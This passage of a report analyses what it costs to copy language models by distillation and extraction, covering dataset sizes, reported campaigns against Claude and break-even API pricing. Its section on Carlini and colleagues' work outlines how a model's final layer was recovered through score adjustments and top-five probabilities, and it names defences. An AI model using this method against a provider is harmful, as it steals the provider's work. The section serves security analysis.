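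For comparison, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used about 800 times as many examples to distill its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller models. Because DeepSeek owned R1, its dataset indicates how much data a developer uses when no one else's prices or limits apply. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. For the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples, DeepSeek generated several answers to each question and kept only correct ones, so the model wrote considerably more than the final dataset contains.

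A third dataset falls between the other two in size. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company Bespoke Labs built it by checking the answers in R1's traces and keeping 16,700 of them. Muennighoff and colleagues list AIME scores for 32-billion-parameter student models trained on each of the three datasets.

| Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.7% |
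| 1,000, selected from 59,029 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50.0% |
| 16,700 | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% |
| About 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% |

Each problem counts for 3.3 points, so the scores of the two models distilled from R1 differ by about three problems, although one was trained on 48 times as much data as the other.

### One exact layer for $4

Distillation produces a student model with its own parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) instead recovered some of the target model's actual parameters, with OpenAI's permission.

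The attack targeted the final layer, a table of numbers W. The rest of the model turns a prompt into h numbers, where h is the model's width. The final layer multiplies these by W to score every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the next token. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns of W, and h may be only a few thousand when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

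If an attacker collects lists for many random prompts, each list after the first h is a linear combination of earlier ones, so the number of independent lists equals the width. Standard matrix algebra then recovers W multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix.

OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token. The attackers raised the scores of four tokens at a time until these appeared in the top five, worked out their original scores from the returned probabilities, and moved on to the next four.

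Recovering the layer cost $4 for a small model called ada and $12 for a larger one called babbage. Carlini and colleagues confirmed the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo but didn't extract the layer, which they estimated would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

None of this yields a working copy, because W only converts the model's internal result into scores for tokens. The attacker still lacks all the layers that compute that result from a prompt, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. The stolen layer does reveal the model's width, which is a clue to its total size, and it may help with other attacks.

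The $4 attack took up to 20 million queries. At 60 requests a minute, one account would need up to 231 days to send them, so a rate limit would have been a far greater obstacle than the price. OpenAI would have had to charge 2,500 times as much to raise the cost of the attack to $10,000.

OpenAI and Google instead changed what their APIs allow. According to Carlini and colleagues, refusing requests that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive. They also considered limiting the number of score adjustments for each prompt. The provider would have to count the adjustments across all customers, because an attacker could otherwise divide the work among several accounts.

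### Published estimates by type of copy

The table covers the attempts with a known dataset size and a measured result. A dash in the fees column means the researchers give no figure.

| What the attacker copies | Examples or queries | Fees | Student | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for gaps in evidence | 1,000 reasoning steps | $8 | 7-billion-parameter model | 87% of the teacher's F1 score | *StepGap* |
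| Answering questions about a passage | 83,335 examples from 100,000 requests | $50 | RoBERTa-Large | 75% exactly right; victim 74% | Birch and colleagues |
| Recalling facts | 6,000 examples | – | LLaMA 13B | 27, up from 20; victim 31 | Gudibande and colleagues |
| Following instructions | 52,000 examples | under $500 | LLaMA 7B | 90 wins to the victim's 89 | Taori and colleagues |
| Conversation in general | up to 150 million tokens | none | LLaMA 13B | Similar style; facts 15, down from 20 | Gudibande and colleagues |
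| Competition mathematics | 1,000 examples from 59,029 requests | – | Qwen2.5-32B | 50% on AIME, up from 26.7% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Reasoning in several fields | 804,745 examples, 4.3 billion tokens | none (own model) | 32-billion-parameter model | 72.6% on AIME | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Exact final layer of ada | up to 20 million queries | $4 | none | One layer, not a working model | Carlini and colleagues |

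### Why the counts differ so much

Much of the variation in cost comes from how many abilities are being copied. Training on six thousand questions of one kind improved the LLaMA students' recall of facts, while training on a much larger and more varied set made it worse. Copying several abilities therefore probably requires a separate dataset for each.

The student's base model, the model before it trains on the victim's answers, may matter even more. Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model improved the student more than extra data did, and concluded that this kind of training mainly teaches a model to draw on what it already knows. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their own result, that Qwen had already been trained on a great deal of reasoning and the 1,000 traces only activated it. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) argues instead that a teacher's traces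 can add elements of reasoning that the student lacked.

This disagreement matters to a provider because, if the traces mostly activate existing ability, the number of queries needed will fall whenever someone releases a better free model, whatever the provider does. The base model may even have learned from some of the victim model's answers already. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages in its training data, and acknowledged that its base model may have learned from them indirectly.

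Careful selection can replace a large amount of training data. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student on 1,000 traces chosen by their full selection method, it scored 50 percent on the AIME. Training on the whole pool of 59,000 gave 53.3 percent, which they regard as no substantial gain. But the exam has so few problems that the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 13 points in favor of the small set to 20 in favor of the large one. When they chose the 1,000 traces at random, the student scored 36.7 percent, and when they chose only for variety, it scored 26.7 percent, no better than before training.

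Larger experiments suggest that more data still helps. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on datasets of 316 to 31,600 examples, and its average score rose with dataset size. Selecting better examples raised the score at every size. With 31,600 examples, the best source of programming questions beat the worst by 17 points, and combining two good sources beat combining 16 sources by five points. *NaturalThoughts* also reports steady gains from adding traces, even randomly chosen ones. An attacker who selects examples carefully therefore needs fewer of them to reach a given score, but can usually still improve the student by buying more.

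Selecting the questions also costs money. To build the final dataset of 1.2 million examples, Guha and colleagues started with about three million mathematics questions. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, answer each one briefly, and they kept the questions with the longest answers. The expensive teacher then answered each remaining question 16 times, so the 1.2 million examples come from only about 75,000 questions. Finding this method took more than 1,000 experiments, more than many copiers could afford, but anyone can now use it for free.

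The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues trained better student models on traces from QwQ-32B than on traces from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scores higher on most of the tests. Anyone can download QwQ-32B and run it without a provider's limits, which lowers the cost of the attacker's alternative (B). A provider whose model leads the benchmarks can't assume that its traces are worth more to an attacker than those from a freely available model.

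### What a reasoning trace is worth

The attacker also has to decide whether to pay for the teacher model's reasoning or only its final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares the two options using a small student model (Llama-3.2-3B) and three commercial teachers (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview).

| Training data | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH (competition problems) |
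|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from the commercial models | 51.8% to 54.8% | 12.1% to 16.3% |

Nearly all the improvement on arithmetic came from the traces. The student scored below one percent before training, which suggests that part of the gain came from learning how to set out an answer. On the competition problems, the traces added between one and five points. The student also improved when trained on summaries of the traces, though less than with the full versions.

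Traces also cost more than answers because they are longer. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) puts them at 5 to 20 times the length of ordinary answers, so one trace costs as much as 5 to 20 answers. An attacker who wants arithmetic ability should clearly buy traces. For the competition problems, spending the same money on more answers might achieve more, though this experiment didn't test that. A mixture may be the best value, since models in *Scale or Reason?* gained most of the benefit when only a quarter to a half of their training data contained reasoning.

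An attacker's results from a fixed number of queries depend on the extraction method. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares methods that each send 1,000 queries. Birch's method, which keeps only the answer from each reply, produced a student with an average accuracy of 61.1 percent over six tasks. QEDKS, which trains on complete replies, produced a student with 59.1 percent accuracy, but that student's text resembled the victim's more closely, scoring 0.35 on a similarity measure compared with 0.07 for Birch's method.

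### The shape of the cost curve

Studies that train a student model on increasing amounts of data mostly find large early gains and smaller later ones. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model on exercises that a program generated from public documents. The model scored 13.7 before training, 20.2 after 1,000 exercises and 22.8 after 9,625, so about the first tenth of the data produced 71 percent of the gain. *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* (2026) used records of a teacher model's searches to train student models to search databases of linked facts. A tenth of the records produced about half of the total improvement.

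These studies plot scores against the number of examples, so estimating the cost requires assuming a price. If a trace is 6,000 tokens long, about the average for mathematics in DeepSeek's dataset, and the provider charges $10 per million tokens, each trace costs six cents. The 16,700 traces behind the 63.3 percent AIME score would then cost about $1,000, and the 800,000 examples behind the 72.6 percent score would cost about $48,000. The extra $47,000 would add nine points, compared with 37 for the first $1,000. Discarded answers would increase both totals.

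The curve can also shift. Guha and colleagues compare 7-billion-parameter student models trained on four successive datasets, each priced at six cents in the table.

| Traces | Hypothetical bill | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | $1,000 | 12.7% |
| 114,000 | $6,800 | 25.3% |
| 1 million | $60,000 | 38.7% |
| 1.2 million | $72,000 | 53.3% |

In the first three rows, each further gain of about 13 points costs several times as much as the one before, which is the usual pattern. Between the last two rows, the bill rises by only a fifth but the score rises by nearly 15 points, probably because the researchers had found better questions and a better teacher. A provider that sets its limits based on last year's extraction method may find that a new method needs far fewer queries.

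A curve of this shape makes it hard to deter copying with a cap. Limiting an attacker to 17,000 traces instead of 800,000, at six cents each, would lower the larger student's score by only nine points. That would do little to stop someone who wants a useful model, but those points may decide whether a rival laboratory can compete with the victim for customers. Rivals also tend to want broad abilities, such as programming with tools over many steps. Both motives help explain why the largest campaign Anthropic described involved millions of exchanges.

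A few hundred dollars is enough to copy an ability when the task is narrow, the answers are short and a free model can already do part of it. Outside those conditions, no single figure describes the cost, because the same spending can produce copies of very different quality. The 59,029 requests to Gemini produced a copy that scored 36.7 or 50 percent, depending on which 1,000 answers the researchers kept. Before a provider can estimate n, it must specify the ability it wants to protect, the best base model a copier could start from, and the score at which it would start losing customers to a copy.

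## Pricing a large campaign against the cost of building the model

In 2026 Anthropic published the number of exchanges in eight distillation campaigns against its Claude models. The copiers' actual spending is unknown, but at list prices the campaigns would have cost from about $3,000 for the smallest to roughly $40 million or $50 million for the largest, depending on how long the exchanges were. Developing a leading model costs far more, but a copier avoids only part of that cost.

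### From exchanges to dollars

Anthropic attributes the largest campaign, more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Each request included a fixed prompt that made Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7 write out its reasoning before answering, and the operators turned the saved transcripts into training examples.

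According to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which lists the rates in effect from May 12, both models cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Repeated input is cheaper. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps, has to take in the whole history of the task at each step, and the provider can keep that history in a cache instead of processing it again. Writing to the cache costs $6.25 per million tokens and reading from it costs $0.50. The charge for one exchange, in dollars, is therefore

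**p = (5·F + 6.25·W + 0.50·R + 25·O) / 1,000,000**

where F is the number of fresh input tokens, W the number written to the cache, R the number read from it and O the number of output tokens. The bill depends on which of these dominates, so it helps to price three kinds of exchange:

- A short reply, with 1,000 tokens of fresh input and 600 of output, costs 2 cents.
- A long piece of reasoning, with 2,000 tokens of fresh input and 10,000 of output, costs 26 cents.
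- One step of a long agent session, with 95,000 tokens read from the cache, 5,000 written to it and 1,400 of output, costs 11.4 cents.

The agent figures use the token mix that Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) reports for one DeepSeek model on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Input made up 98.6 percent of the tokens, and 94.9 percent of that input came from the cache. The DeepSeek model is much cheaper than Opus and its users may behave differently, so the mix is only a rough guide.

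The table uses the same three charges for every campaign. The counts marked "February" come from Anthropic's first disclosure, and the others come from its September report.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Short replies | Agent sessions | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | $3.0 million | $17.2 million | $39.3 million |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | $460,000 | $2.6 million | $6.0 million |
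| MiniMax, February | 13 million | $260,000 | $1.5 million | $3.4 million |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | $240,000 | $1.4 million | $3.1 million |
| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | $68,000 | $390,000 | $880,000 |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | $68,000 | $390,000 | $880,000 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | $8,000 | $46,000 | $104,000 |
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | $3,000 | $17,000 | $39,000 |

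These figures are estimates, and the true token counts could lie outside all three assumptions. Alibaba wanted written-out reasoning on agent tasks, so its exchanges may have combined a long history with a long output. An agent step with 10,000 tokens of output would cost about 33 cents, bringing the total to about $50 million. Without caching, the agent sessions in the table would have cost Alibaba $81 million instead of $17 million.

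The February rows are less certain because Anthropic didn't name the models involved. Opus 4.5 has the same list price as Opus 4.6, but Sonnet 4.5 costs 40 percent less and the older Opus 4.1 costs three times as much.

Two outside estimates of the February campaigns fall in the same range. *So you want to steal a model?*, a post on a personal blog, assumes 8,000 tokens per exchange, all charged at the output rate, which gives 20 cents an exchange, $2.6 million for MiniMax and $30,000 for DeepSeek. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. He doesn't convert this to dollars, and the bill would depend heavily on the mix of input and output tokens. It would be $3.8 million to $10 million if every token were output,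 but only about $170,000 to $450,000 with the agent mix above.

### Why the real payments were probably lower

Few large copiers would have paid list price. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) reports that customers in China buy access to Claude through resellers at 70 to 90 percent below official prices. At that discount, Alibaba's $39 million would shrink to between $4 million and $12 million. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say the companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Anthropic's batch service also offers legitimate customers half price if they can wait for the answers.

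Some exchanges also had a use besides training. Anthropic found that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as the output of its Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Because it would otherwise have had to run Kimi to answer the same customers, the net cost of the training data was lower than the bill. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of exchanges that other people had already paid for.

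Some of the spending, however, produced no training examples. Alibaba's operators also used Claude to develop internal software for building models, and failed attempts to extract reasoning still used tokens.

The count for Alibaba grew over the summer too. Uren cites a letter in which Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That figure is compatible with the later total, because the other 122 million would require an average of about 2.2 million exchanges a day from June 6 to the end of July, which is below the reported peak. But both figures come from Anthropic, the victim, and cover only the traffic it detected and could attribute.

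### What a leading model costs to develop

The cost of training a model can mean the cost of the single run that produces it, or of all the research that made the run possible. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates of the single-run cost from the research group Epoch AI. By these estimates, the most expensive run as of July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

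The research costs more than the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China) come from documents they filed when they sold shares in Hong Kong. The figures for OpenAI are estimates by Epoch AI.

| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
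|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

The remainder paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. These sums exclude salaries. OpenAI's figure is two years old, and budgets have grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

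The campaigns look cheap compared with these sums. At 26 cents an exchange, MiniMax's campaign would have cost 2.4 percent of its annual spending on R&D computing. Alibaba's would have cost less than 1 percent of what OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024. But this comparison understates the cost of distillation, because a copier that buys 151 million answers still has to train a model on them.

### What the answers replace

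A developer first trains a base model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then turns it into a product in later stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training favors successful attempts. Purchased answers are used mainly in supervised fine-tuning, where they replace examples the developer would otherwise have to write or generate with its own model.

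Denain and Wu suggest that a company some way behind the leaders can skip many experiments because the leaders have already shown what works. Followers can benefit by training on a leader's answers, but ideas also spread through publications and rumors, and just knowing that something is possible helps. Even if distillation stopped completely, followers would therefore keep much of the advantage of coming later.

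The copier must still pay for the base model, the processors and the staff. In 2024 Epoch AI attributed 47 to 67 percent of the development cost of the models it studied to hardware and 29 to 49 percent to research staff. Reinforcement learning also remains expensive because the copier's own model has to generate the attempts it learns from. According to Interconnects, generating them takes most of the computing at this stage, and another model's output can't replace them.

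For a company short of processors, paying for access to someone else's model is partly a way of renting processors. Lambert notes that a research cluster requires a large financial commitment, whereas an API charges only for what the customer uses. Getting access to a banned API is also much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. The team behind Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, used millions of processor-hours on borrowed and donated machines to generate the model's synthetic data. Denain and Wu assume that a rented processor costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At that price, each million hours would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, comparable to the larger estimates for MiniMax's campaign.

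### How much the copiers gained

Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid advances of Chinese laboratories depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

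The agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak evidence, because a large campaign can still add little to a model. They also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Both source models came out months after R1's release in early 2025, so neither could have been used to train the original R1.

Anthropic has somewhat better evidence from its own experiments, in which distillation substantially improved models at coding, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It hasn't published the size of the gains or how good the student models were beforehand. Readers have reason to want those details, because Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses and cites the campaigns in support of export controls on chips.

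Lambert thinks distillation helps but isn't crucial. In February, he judged that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, but he thought the 150 to 400 billion tokens he estimated for the other two laboratories could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's July campaign was about 80 times the size of its first, so "negligible" no longer describes its distillation.

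In a later Interconnects podcast, Lambert and Florian Brand argued that the benefit of distillation was shrinking as reinforcement learning became more important. They said samples from a leading model can help a laboratory start in an unfamiliar domain and save it a few months there. Lambert added that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with the best Chinese models by training on their answers, and nobody has. This is a good argument that distillation alone isn't enough, but distillation could still contribute a lot at laboratories that already have strong base models and plenty of processors.

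The two sides disagree most about reinforcement learning. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, has argued that distillation matters more as this stage grows, because a strong model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert replied that a large run involves perhaps 20 to 40 million attempts, so grading them through a leading API would be "insanely expensive" and probably too slow. His objection about speed is harder to answer than the one about cost. At Opus 4.7's list price, the input tokens for that many attempts, at 50,000 tokens each, would cost $5 million to $10 million. That is a serious expense for a company of MiniMax's size, but less than Alibaba's campaign may have cost.

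Copiers can also use the model they are copying at this stage without having it grade every attempt. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude to score answers against a list of criteria, and that Alibaba used it to develop the simulated environments in which Qwen practices. Lambert himself considers building hard problems and environments the difficult part of current research. If copiers can buy help with that, counting only supervised fine-tuning understates what they gain.

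Denain and Wu's figures allow an indirect test, because a company that skips experiments should spend a larger share of its computing budget on final runs. MiniMax spent 22.6 percent, which fits that prediction, but Z.ai spent only 12.3 percent. Excluding the final runs of MiniMax's video models also lowers its share to about 12 percent, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

The gain probably varies from one laboratory to another. An analyst writing in Interconnect, a newsletter unrelated to Lambert's, expects the loss of distillation to be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies with their own data. Little from the accused companies' side addresses this question. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report for the state-run *Global Times*, quote Tian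 Feng, who attributes the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and points out that distillation is common across the industry. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too.

### The break-even price

The copier pays for its base model, processors and staff whether or not it buys answers, so those costs drop out of the decision. What counts is D, the cost of the work that the answers replace. If developing the ability independently is the best alternative, D takes the place of B in the deterrence condition, and buying n answers stops being worthwhile when each one costs more than

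**D / n**

Dividing this by the list charge for an exchange gives the multiple of list price at which copying and developing cost the same.

The dispute over distillation is in effect a dispute about the value of D. For MiniMax, a low estimate can be based on Lambert's "few months" in one domain. Three months of the company's R&D computing cost about $35 million, and if it divided that equally among four domains, one domain's share would be $8.8 million. The high estimate is $109 million, which would be right if the answers replaced everything MiniMax spent on computing other than final runs. Alibaba's research budget for Qwen isn't public, so the table uses 1 and 10 percent of what OpenAI spent on exploratory computing in 2024 as estimates of the value of the work its campaign replaced.

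| Value of the work replaced (D) | Break-even price per exchange | Multiple of list price, short replies | Agent sessions | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, $8.8 million | $0.68 | 34 | 6 | 2.6 |
| MiniMax, $109 million | $8.39 | 420 | 74 | 32 |
| Alibaba, $45 million | $0.30 | 15 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Alibaba, $450 million | $2.98 | 149 | 26 | 11 |

The range is very wide, mostly because D and the length of the exchanges are unknown. Prices might deter a copier only if distillation contributes as little as the skeptics claim and the exchanges are long enough to be expensive. If distillation is the core of these companies' development, no plausible price would stop them.

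If a copier pays 10 to 30 percent of list price and keeps that discount when prices rise, the break-even price multiple is 3.3 to 10 times higher. For MiniMax, the lowest figure in the table would rise from 2.6 to between 9 and 26.

Honest customers would pay the full increase. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The tokens cost 50 cents, and running the session costs another 8 cents. The next table applies this example to a hypothetical company where 50 developers each run 100 such sessions a month, and raises only the token price.

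| Multiple of list price | One session | The company's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.58 | $2,900 |
| 2.6 | $1.38 | $6,900 |
| 11 | $5.58 | $27,900 |
| 32 | $16.08 | $80,400 |

The company would pay this every month, while a copier pays only until it has enough data. *So you want to steal a model?* concludes that copying would still be worthwhile at double the price, and that any price high enough to discourage copying would also drive away customers. The table mostly supports this. Doubling the price would reverse the decision in only one of its twelve cases, Alibaba's long reasoning at the lower value of D, and a reseller's discount could make copying worthwhile again there.

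*Distilling The Moat* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) attributes the low cost of distillation to heavily subsidized prices, and argues that providers can't afford to raise them because they would lose enterprise customers whose fees they need to repay their debts. Providers also rely on free tiers for marketing, and a copier that spread its requests thinly enough across free accounts would not pay the higher prices.

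If an ability would earn the copier less than it costs to develop (D), the break-even point is its value to the copier (V) instead of D. V may be lower for companies that earn less from AI. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

A freely available teacher such as QwQ-32B also lowers D. At the rates above, MiniMax's $3.4 million would rent roughly 1.1 to 2.3 million processor-hours to run such a model. Brand considers it an open question how much better a student becomes when it learns from the newest Claude's examples instead of those of an open model two generations older. Where the difference is small, list prices may already be close to break-even. In February, Lambert thought no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6's all-round competence at agent tasks, but he expected that lead to narrow within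 months.

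## What falling prices do to the deterrent

A price that deters copying today may not deter it next year, because the cost of a given level of language model performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an extraction that costs $10 million today would cost about $770,000 in one year and $59,000 in two. But an ability is also worth less to a copier as it ages, so the deterrent weakens only if the cost of extraction falls faster than the value of the copy.

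### What falls 13-fold a year

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold drop.

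On average, the cost of reaching a given score fell 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 66 percent a quarter, and slowed to 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition and better technology bring the price down. The decline can also be uneven, as on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on that test changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

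The cost of a question is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. The leading models' price per token has not fallen steadily. The table gives list prices per million tokens. The OpenAI prices up to GPT-5.4 were taken in March 2026 from UsagePricing, a site that tracks API charges, and may differ from the launch prices. Most of the rest come from the companies' own pages, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

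| Provider | Model | Released | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2024 | $2.50 | $10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 2026 | $2.50 | $15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3.5 (small) | 2024 | $0.80 | $4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 2025 | $1 | $5 |
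| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 2025 | $15 | $75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | $5 | $25 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

GPT-6 Astra's output costs five times as much as GPT-4o's. Anthropic cut its top price by two-thirds in 2025, doubled it with the Fable models and has since lowered it by a fifth.

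The leading models also use more tokens per task because they reason for longer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the leading models on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

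The number of tokens needed to reach a given score can fall steeply. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27 percent on FrontierMath. One used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and the other used 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have roughly tripled. A customer who wanted correct answers would have paid less, but a copier who wanted long reasoning traces to train on would have paid about three times as much for the same amount of text.

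### The same bill a year later

A copier saves more by waiting for prices to fall if it can switch models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares 21,024 posted prices with the models' capabilities. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of any one model fell only about 7 percent a year. The average price per token, adjusted for capability, fell about 40 percent a year, entirely because more capable models came on sale.

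The table applies these rates to a $10 million query bill, assuming the number of exchanges stays the same and the rates continue. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which uses measured costs per task, gives the fastest recent decline.

| What the copier buys | Estimate | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the same model | Zhu | $9.3 million | $8.7 million |
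| Tokens at the average price for equal capability | Zhu | $6.0 million | $3.6 million |
| The cheapest route to the same score | Gundlach and colleagues | $1 million to $2 million | $100,000 to $400,000 |
| The cheapest route to the same score | Roodman and Bye | $770,000 | $59,000 |
| The same capability, priced per task | CatalystNeuro | $330,000 | $11,000 |

The first row describes a copier who wants fidelity to one particular model and gains almost nothing by waiting for prices to fall. A copier who wants a particular ability can use any model that has it, so the lower rows fit that case better.

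Even then, the saving is probably less than 13-fold for the abilities that large copiers want. The five benchmarks don't cover programming or long agent tasks, and Zhu could not establish any decline in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. Epoch AI also warns that small distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere, so a cheap model that matches an older one's score may be a worse teacher.

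Falling query prices also don't reduce the copier's other costs. Suppose the $10 million campaign also has fixed costs of $1 million for accounts and for training the student. After two years at the 13-fold rate, the total is $1.06 million, about a tenth of the original $11 million, and queries account for less than 6 percent of it. Doubling the price per query would then add only $59,000.

### Whether the copy loses value faster

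Pricing deters extraction when the extraction bill exceeds the break-even point. If both fall 13-fold in a year, their ratio doesn't change, so an extraction that was unprofitable remains unprofitable.

In this hypothetical example, the bill starts at $10 million and falls by 66 percent a quarter, the rate Roodman and Bye found for newly reached scores. The copy is worth $8 million at launch, and the two right-hand columns use different assumed rates of decline in that value.

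| Months after launch | Bill | Value halves each quarter (ratio) | Value falls 75 percent each quarter (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $8 million (1.25) | $8 million (1.25) |
| 3 | $3.4 million | $4 million (0.85) | $2 million (1.7) |
| 6 | $1.2 million | $2 million (0.58) | $500,000 (2.3) |

In the first case, the price deters copying at launch but not three months later, so the copier only has to wait. In the second case, copying becomes less worthwhile the longer the copier waits.

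No one has measured how quickly the value of a copy falls, but free models limit how long it can stay high. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) that can run on a single consumer graphics processor trail the leading models by a year or less. Larger open-weight models may catch up sooner. Once a free model has the ability a copier wants, the copier has little reason to pay anyone for it. Extraction may then stop because of the free model rather than the provider's prices, but the provider will have lost its exclusive product anyway.

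Falling prices make the training data for a copied model cheaper, but they also reduce what the copy can earn. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear because the leading developers keep making each level of ability cheaper. By the same reasoning, a rival that copies last year's model has to compete with the developer's own low-cost version.

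A provider therefore needs to re-estimate both sides at each model release and price cut. The most important period is the first few months after launch, before free models catch up.

### Why a provider can't simply charge more

Competition limits how far a provider can raise its prices. Gundlach and colleagues compared proprietary models with open-weight ones, which sell for close to the cost of running them because many companies can host them. The price of a given level of performance fell somewhat faster among the proprietary models, and they attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins.

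Anthropic charges 20 percent less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, although the newer model is more capable. OpenAI charges half as much for GPT-6 Sol, its mid-priced model, as for GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider that raised prices to discourage copying would do so while its competitors were cutting theirs.

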